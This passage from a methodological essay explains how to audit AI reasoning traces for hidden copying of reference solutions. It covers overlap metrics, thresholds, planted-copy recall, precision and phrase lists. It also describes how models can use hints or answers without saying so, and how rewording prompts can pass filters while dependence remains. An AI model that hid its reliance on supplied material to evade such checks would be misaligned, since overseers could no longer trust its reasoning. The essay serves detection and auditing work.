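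Before scoring any traces, the program should remove n-grams that the writer could have taken from the rest of the prompt. Let P be the problem statement, instructions and any worked examples, but not the reference text itself. Containment then becomes

$$
C_{\text{sub}}=\frac{|(G(R)\setminus G(P))\cap G(T)|}{|G(R)\setminus G(P)|},
$$

where G(R)∖G(P) is the set of n-grams that occur in the reference text but not in P. Subtracting the complete prompt would be a mistake if it contained the solution, since no n-grams would be left to compare.

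Suppose a solution has 200 n-grams, and 60 of them restate the problem. Here are two traces with the same raw score:

| Trace | Matches with the restatement | Other matches | Raw containment | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 60 of 60 | 10 of 140 | 35% | 7% |
| Copied | 0 of 60 | 70 of 140 | 35% | 50% |

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave language models the titles and abstracts of real research papers and had them write the rest. To check whether the models had memorised the originals, they searched for shared 13-grams, ignoring any that also occurred in the abstract. As a control, they also compared each generated paper with a different paper from the same collection.

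Very little overlap remained. The originals contained at most 0.03% of the 13-grams in GPT-6-sol's first drafts, and the unrelated papers contained none. The longest shared runs were mostly reference list entries, the titles given to the models, and one widely reported table of figures.

GPT-4o's first drafts overlapped more with the older papers, at 0.27%. Zamaraeva and colleagues think GPT-4o had nearly copied the abstracts, and line breaks and hyphens in the text extracted from the PDFs stopped the program from recognising them. The program should therefore normalise P the same way as the other texts. In the running example, the problem and the solution both contain "`$n$` up to `$100$`", but a comma follows it in the solution. Unless the program ignores that comma, it won't subtract this 4-gram.

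Subtraction removes only text that was visible, so it leaves formulas that follow from the problem. This is probably why so much overlap remained in Lorup's masked model.

### From blind scores to a threshold

The auditor can now score the blind traces and choose an acceptable false-positive rate, which is the share of traces with no copying that the rule flags. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of blind traces reach.

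The false-positive rate can be estimated more precisely with more blind traces. With 1,000 traces, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate is likely to be between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 100, the threshold depends on a single trace, and the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. These ranges assume that the traces are independent. A threshold set from a thousand traces for ten problems may be accurate for those ten but not for a new one, so it is better to have a few traces for each of many problems.

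One trace per problem isn't enough, because the same model can give very different results from the same prompt. Moumoula and colleagues ran each combination of project and coding agent three times. In 7 of 18 combinations, the three rewrites fell on both sides of the study's 25% similarity threshold.

Overlap without copying also varies between problems. Blind traces for an exercise on the quadratic formula may contain 40% of the solution, while those for an open-ended counting problem may contain 5%. A single threshold would flag too many traces for the first problem and miss copies for the second. If each problem has several blind traces, the auditor can subtract their average score from each new trace's score and set the threshold on the difference. When the program scores a blind trace this way, it should leave that trace out of the average.

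The threshold must also account for the number of comparisons. If an auditor compares each trace with all 5,319 solutions in Zhang, Chow and colleagues' mathematics data, a false-positive rate of 1% per comparison would produce about 53 false matches per trace. To set the threshold, the program should run the same search on the blind traces and use each trace's highest score. An auditor who flags a trace when any of three metrics reaches its own 1% threshold may also wrongly flag up to 3% of traces that contain no copying.

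Finally, the auditor should check the threshold on blind traces for problems that weren't used to set it. If it flags 4% of these traces instead of 1%, the first set of problems was too small or too different from the new ones.

### Planting copies to measure recall

Blind traces show how often a rule flags text that wasn't copied, but not its recall, the share of copied traces it flags. To measure recall, the auditor can insert passages from the solutions into blind traces and run the rule on the altered traces. This tests whether the metric finds copied text, whereas Lorup planted strings in the source to test whether a model would repeat them.

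The copies should vary in length and in how heavily the auditor edits them. The next table gives the expected recall for a 40-word passage when the rule requires an unbroken run of a given length. These values hold if each word has the same independent chance of changing and no word is inserted or deleted.

| Words changed | Run of 8 words | Run of 13 words | Run of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99% | 96% | 72% |
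| 10% | 99% | 79% | 36% |
| 20% | 84% | 33% | 6% |

The threshold has to be high enough to exclude the innocent overlap found in blind traces. A threshold of eight words will find most copies even when one word in five has changed, but a threshold of 20 words will miss nearly all of them.

Random substitutions are easy to generate but don't look much like a model's edits. The auditor should include changes like those in the lightly edited line, along with interruptions and reordered steps, and can also ask the model to copy a solution with small changes. The results still apply only to the kinds of edits in the test, so a recall of 95% on planted copies doesn't measure recall on paraphrases if the test contained none.

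### How many flags are correct?

Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 traces, and 2% of them contain copied text. The rule has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 copied traces and 980 of the 98,000 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,600 out of 2,580, or 62%. In general, if a share π of the traces is copied, the recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

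$$
\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.
$$

Here is how precision changes in other cases, again with 100,000 traces:

| Copied | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80% | 1% | 160 | 998 | 14% |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 1,600 | 980 | 62% |
| 20% | 80% | 1% | 16,000 | 800 | 95% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.1% | 1,200 | 98 | 92% |

A stricter threshold may be worthwhile even though it misses more copies. In the last row, it loses 400 correct flags but removes 882 false ones, which is a good trade for an auditor who plans to publish accusations.

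Precision also depends on how well the auditor knows the false-positive rate. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 blind traces could have a true rate of 1.7%. In the original example, this would raise the number of false flags from 980 to 1,666 and reduce precision to 49%.

The auditor can also estimate how many traces are copied without reading any of them. If the rule flags a share F of all traces, then

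$$
\pi=\frac{F-f}{r-f}.
$$

In the original example, F is 2.58%, which gives (0.0258 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01) = 2%. If the rule flags only about 1% of the traces, that is no more than it would flag in a dataset without copying. Any error in the recall test also affects the estimated share. If real copies are harder to find than planted ones, the true share is higher.

### Reading the flagged passages

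Someone still has to read the flagged passages, since a long match can be innocent. Sorokina and colleagues checked the first 20 pairs of articles on their final list and found clear plagiarism in 16. Of the other four pairs, one quoted the same passage from Einstein, one shared many references, one had the same author under two spellings of the name, and one was a single article that had appeared in the proceedings of two workshops.

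The first pairs on a list may also be easier to judge than the rest. On their list, 318 of the 677 pairs shared only four sentences, the minimum for inclusion. An auditor should therefore read a random sample of flags as well as the highest-scoring ones. For the example with 2,580 flags, a random sample of 100 would estimate precision to within about 10 percentage points.

The reviewer should also read what comes before the matching passage in the trace. A formula that follows from the three lines before it is probably an independent derivation. A match is more suspicious if the passage appears without preparation, introduces symbols that the trace has not defined, or repeats a mistake from the solution. Reviewers can mistake independent work for copying, so the auditor should mix in some blind traces that reached the threshold, without telling reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers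 call a third of those blind traces copied, their verdicts on the other traces should be treated as cautiously as the metric's.

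## What copying leaves no verbatim overlap?

A trace can depend on the reference text without sharing its wording. Here are four invented lines for the running example, starting with the earlier paraphrase. In each case, the model could see the two-sentence solution:

| What the model took | The line | Longest run shared with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| The argument, reworded | `Neighbouring whole numbers always multiply to something even, which leaves only the question of whether three goes into either of them.` | 1 word |
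| The argument, in German | `Da $n^2+n=n(n+1)$ das Produkt zweier aufeinanderfolgender Zahlen ist, ist es immer gerade.` | 1 word |
| The plan | `Parity takes care of itself here. That leaves 3, so count its multiples first and then the numbers just below them.` | 1 word |
| The final answer | `My guess is 66, about two thirds of the range. Let me see whether that works out.` | 1 word |

The independently derived line from the first section shares two words with the solution, so a threshold low enough to flag any of these lines would flag that one too. Counting characters instead of words doesn't help, because the German line and the independent line each contain four of the solution's 13-character n-grams, all from the factorisation.

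A better metric can't fully solve this, because an overlap score depends only on the reference solution and the trace. If a model that saw the solution writes a trace that it could also have written without seeing it, the score is the same in both cases. Any other method that looks only at the texts has the same limit, including careful reading by a person.

### A borrowed plan

A model can follow a one-line plan without repeating it. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write short hints for a larger one. On 1,000 hard mathematics problems, the larger model solved 19.0% within 128 attempts without hints, 23.9% with hints meant for other problems, and 39.2% with hints for the right problem. Most of the gain therefore came from problem-specific information in the hints, though very few hints stated the answer.

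Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's trace and let them continue it. On AIME problems, 88% of the weaker models' first correct answers came before the answer had appeared in the text they were given. The researchers also looked at 494 openings that had let a model solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. Of these, 235 mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases, and 234 mainly supplied intermediate results.

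Both studies show that a plan can help a model that doesn't have the answer. Because they scored answers and not wording, they don't show how often the resulting trace shares no words with the plan.

### Reasoning towards a known answer

A prompt that contains only the final answer gives the model almost nothing to copy, but the answer can still change the whole trace. Lee and colleagues tested this on 935 mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the problem. In the second, it also contained the answer, and the model had to write reasoning that arrived at it. In the third, the prompt contained the problem and the answer, with instructions to derive the result first and give the answer only at the end. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model, the student, on the traces from each condition.

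| How the model wrote the traces | Answer appears in the first fifth of the trace | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 26.6% | 95.1% |
| Answer visible, derive first | 36.0% | 90.7% |
| Answer visible, reason towards it | 47.4% | 78.9% |

The model scored 95.2% before fine-tuning, so training on the blind traces did no harm, while training on the traces that reasoned towards the answer lowered the student's score by about 16 points. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the student trained on blind traces scored 71.7% and the one trained on traces that reasoned towards the answer scored 44.4%. The second student also gave no answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the first. Traces written with the answer visible were usually shorter, but cutting the blind traces to the same length barely changed the result (95.0%).

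The instruction affected the loss more than the visible answer did. Two milder instructions reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points, even though the answer was still in the prompt. So a trace from a model that saw the answer can still be nearly harmless as training data.

An early answer is weak evidence that any single trace reasoned towards that answer. If a dataset contained equal numbers of blind traces and traces that reasoned towards the answer, only 64% of the traces with an early answer would have reasoned towards it. Counting only answers in the first twentieth of the trace would raise this to 76%, since the answer appeared there in 41.9% of the traces that reasoned towards it and 13.3% of the blind ones.

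How often the model gives the answer early also depends heavily on the problem. On problems where the model gave the answer early when it could see it, 48.9% of the blind traces did too, compared with 6.0% on the other problems. Blind traces for the same problem are therefore the right comparison here as well.

The rate is more useful for a whole dataset. If 37% of Qwen3-8B's traces for these problems gave the answer early, that would suggest that about half came from a model reasoning towards a visible answer. But the sign doesn't appear in every model. Lee and colleagues tested eight, and in one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, seeing the answer changed the rate by only 0.2 points. (That model also lost only 1.2 points from training on the traces.)

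Student models can also learn to answer early. Neither student could see an answer, but the one trained on traces that reasoned towards the answer gave its own answer early in 48.7% of its outputs, compared with 36.5% for the one trained on blind traces. An early answer may therefore come from a model's training rather than its prompt.

### Searching for a short answer

AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, which are too short for any of the n-gram rules in this field to detect. To find when an answer first appears, Cheng and colleagues searched for the correct integer as a standalone number, so 66 would not match 166 or 660.

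This search also finds coincidences. A blind trace for the running example might list the multiples of 3 up to 100, which include 66. A model might also guess the right number, reject it and derive it much later. Small answers produce the most coincidental matches, since almost every trace contains a 2. The search can also miss an answer, for example if the trace has "sixty-six" or leaves the sum as 33 + 33.

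On AIME, coincidental matches were probably not very common. When the weaker models had to answer immediately from a partial trace, their accuracy rose almost in step with the share of traces in which the search had found the answer. If the search had often matched unrelated numbers, that share would have been much higher than the models' accuracy.

The alternative is to use a model judge. Cheng and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where the answer may be a phrase or a filled-in grid. The judge read the trace in ten segments and identified the first one that explicitly gave the complete answer. They instructed it not to solve the problem or combine separate fragments. They checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, so its error rate on such cases is probably below about 3%.

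Labiad and colleagues used a judge to check whether their hints revealed the answer, because short answers often matched unrelated text by accident. The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. But it looked only for hints that stated the answer or something equal to it, so the 0.44% doesn't include hints that nearly reveal the answer. For example, "add the 33 values from each case" could pass, although it leaves only one addition.

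### Lists of telltale phrases

Models sometimes mention a hint openly, and a program can search for such remarks. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 12 phrases. Seven mention a hint: "the hint says", "according to the hint", "using the hint", "use the hint", "from the hint", "given hint" and "final answer hint". The other five mention a solution or an answer: "reference solution(s)", "reference answer", "given answer", "are given the answer" and "user gave the answer". The search ignores capitalization but otherwise matches every character literally, so "reference solution(s)" matches only text that includes the brackets. Deleting the "(s)" before reusing the list avoids this problem.

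Traces that a model wrote with the reference solution in its prompt averaged 26.35 matches. Wu and colleagues' own method gives the model a hint but lets it choose only tokens that would have had a probability above 2% without the hint. Traces written this way averaged 0.015 matches.

The 0.015 is less reassuring than it looks. For the 588 traces from their own method, the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol check every use of the words "hint" and "reference". This check found nine mentions that the list had missed. Those nine account for the whole rate (9/588 = 0.015), so the list itself apparently found nothing. The extra check would also have missed a remark about "the answer key" or "the solution provided".

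A match is not certain evidence of this behaviour, although Wu and colleagues treat it as such. "Given answer" also matches "the given answer choices", and "from the hint" may refer to a hint in the problem statement. A model can also learn such phrases in training, as Yang and colleagues' self-distilled model probably did when it mentioned a reference solution that wasn't in its prompt. The average can also mislead because it counts matches instead of traces, so a single trace stuck in a loop could contribute hundreds.

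*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a measured example of false positives. A model wrote research proposals while it could see criteria based on a real paper. The researchers searched for phrases such as "the rubric says" and read all 50 outputs from each version of the prompt. Without precautions, all 50 outputs referred to the criteria. The researchers tried six precautions, and three of them still had two flagged outputs each (4%). For two of those three, both flags were false positives caused by the word "criterion" in its ordinary academic sense.

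One of the most successful methods rewrote the criteria as observations that the model had supposedly made in its own reading. None of its 50 outputs mentioned the criteria, but the outputs still depended on them. Average compliance with the criteria rose from 84% to 100%. ROUGE-L similarity to the reference proposal also rose, from 0.147 to 0.193, though differences in format may explain part of that increase.

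Wu and colleagues' results are similar. They measured how much easier a trace makes it to predict the reference solution:

$$
A_{\text{prob}}=\frac{\ell(A\mid Q,R)-\ell(A\mid Q)}{-\ell(A\mid Q)},
$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the solution A, Q is the problem and R is the trace. (They count negative scores as 0.) If the solution costs an average of 1 bit per token after the problem alone and 0.9 bits after the problem and trace, the score is 10%. In a controlled comparison, restricting the model's choice of tokens cut phrase matches from 25.44 per trace to 0.02. On the 60 problems solved both with and without the restriction, this score fell only from 8.4% to 5.6%.

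Some of the remaining 5.6% must be unrelated to copying, since any correct trace makes a correct solution easier to predict. That share is hard to determine because the model had failed all 64 blind attempts at each of these problems, so the researchers had no correct blind traces for comparison.

### How much do string comparisons miss?

The best evidence comes from benchmark contamination. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, texts with the same content as a test question but different wording. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and all of the instruction-tuning data, about 260 GB of text. A model judge then read the closest matches for each question. Among the 100 closest matches, the judge found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in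 MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when only the closest match was counted, so the result depends heavily on how many matches the judge reads.

These duplicates had survived Olmo 3's decontamination, but that alone doesn't show that n-grams can't detect them. As *Olmo 3* explains, the developers concentrated their n-gram search on midtraining, a late stage of pretraining, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end. Outside midtraining, one instruction-tuning dataset still contained exact copies of 70% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

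*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), another version of the same research, has a fairer test. It applies published decontamination methods directly to confirmed pairs of duplicates, and they remove few of them. Filters that use embeddings can also fail. One based on a code-embedding model, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, removed only 0.20% of the pairs it was tested on.

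In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared string matching with embeddings on text that models had memorised from their later training. They conservatively estimate that approximate string matching would have undercounted this text by a factor of ten. They attribute this to trivial differences that lower the string score, so better normalisation might close part of the gap.

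Neither result shows what share of the copying in reasoning traces an auditor would miss. Spiesberger and colleagues counted texts with equivalent content, many of which nobody had copied, and Barbero and colleagues studied recall from training. A model with a solution in its prompt may copy more literally. In Lee and colleagues' programming experiment, 92.1% of the traces written with a reference solution visible contained a verbatim fragment of it, compared with 12.2% of the traces written without it. So at most 7.9% of the traces written with the solution visible could have used it without reproducing a fragment verbatim.

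### What embeddings and model judges add

Embeddings can find reworded and translated copies because texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. A judge can then compare the steps of the argument in the reasoning trace with those in the reference text. Neither method can determine where the similarity came from.

In one of the MBPP duplicates, the task is to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution uses a stack, while the matching code in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The judge counted the two as duplicates because they do the same job, but whoever wrote the training code may never have seen the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that such duplicates can arise independently. Matching solutions can also arise independently in the running example, because most people who solve the problem will factor n² + n and then look for multiples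 of 3.

High similarity doesn't guarantee equivalent content. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt can have similar embeddings while expressing different ideas. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on texts that were close to questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, but weren't duplicates. The model's score hardly changed, whereas training on exact or reworded duplicates raised it by about 20 points.

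Judges are more reliable on some questions than on others. Cheng and colleagues agreed with their judge in all 100 checks of whether a passage stated the answer, but in only 42 of 50 checks of whether a passage supplied an approach or intermediate results. Deciding whether a trace borrowed the solution's idea is more like the second task, so errors are likely.

An auditor should therefore run the same search and the same judge on blind traces too, and compare the results. If token probabilities are available, the auditor can also use the likelihood-swap test, which doesn't require shared words.

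### What a verbatim filter leaves behind

Suppose a developer removes every trace that overlaps too much with its solution. One objection is that this leaves the reworded copies in the dataset and makes it look clean. Here is a hypothetical example in which the filter removes 90% of verbatim copies and 1% of everything else:

| Kind of trace | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
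| Reworded copy | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Independent | 80,000 | 800 | 79,200 |

The objection is right about the copies that remain. The reworded share of copies rises from half to 91%, and an auditor who runs the same filter again will find almost nothing. But the filter has still helped, because copies of both kinds together fall from 20% of the dataset to 12%. These results are only arithmetic, and they assume that the filter removes reworded copies no more often than independent traces.

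The effect is larger if the developer keeps adjusting the process until the filter stops flagging traces. Replacing the removed traces with new ones that pass adds only about 1,100 reworded copies in this example. Changing the prompt can add many more by turning verbatim copies into reworded ones. Something close to this happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where a new prompt removed every mention of the criteria but the proposals followed them more closely than before.

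Lee and colleagues came closest to measuring how much harm the remaining copies do, though they filtered traces by when the answer appeared instead of by overlap. They divided the 935 traces written with the answer visible into 438 with an early answer and 497 without one, and trained a student on each group. To allow for differences between the problems, they compared each student with one trained on blind traces for the same problems.

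| Training traces | Blind | Answer visible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 points |
| No early answer | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 points |

The traces with an early answer were much more harmful than the others, but dropping them removed only about half of the 16-point loss from the full set. Training on the remaining traces still lowered the student's score by 8.6 points, although their final answers were correct and they lacked the obvious symptom of an early answer.

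Another of their experiments suggests that the visible symptom, an early answer, itself causes much of the drop in the student's score. They deleted only the line that first stated the answer from each trace with an early answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

Neither result can be assumed to hold for worked solutions. A trace that rewords a good solution may teach a student useful steps, while one that reasons towards a bare answer may teach it to guess and then justify the guess. A direct test would filter traces by their overlap with a visible worked solution, train one student on those that pass and another on blind traces for the same problems, and compare their scores. Lee and colleagues' programming data would be a natural place to start, but removing every trace with a verbatim fragment would leave only about 30 of the 379 traces.
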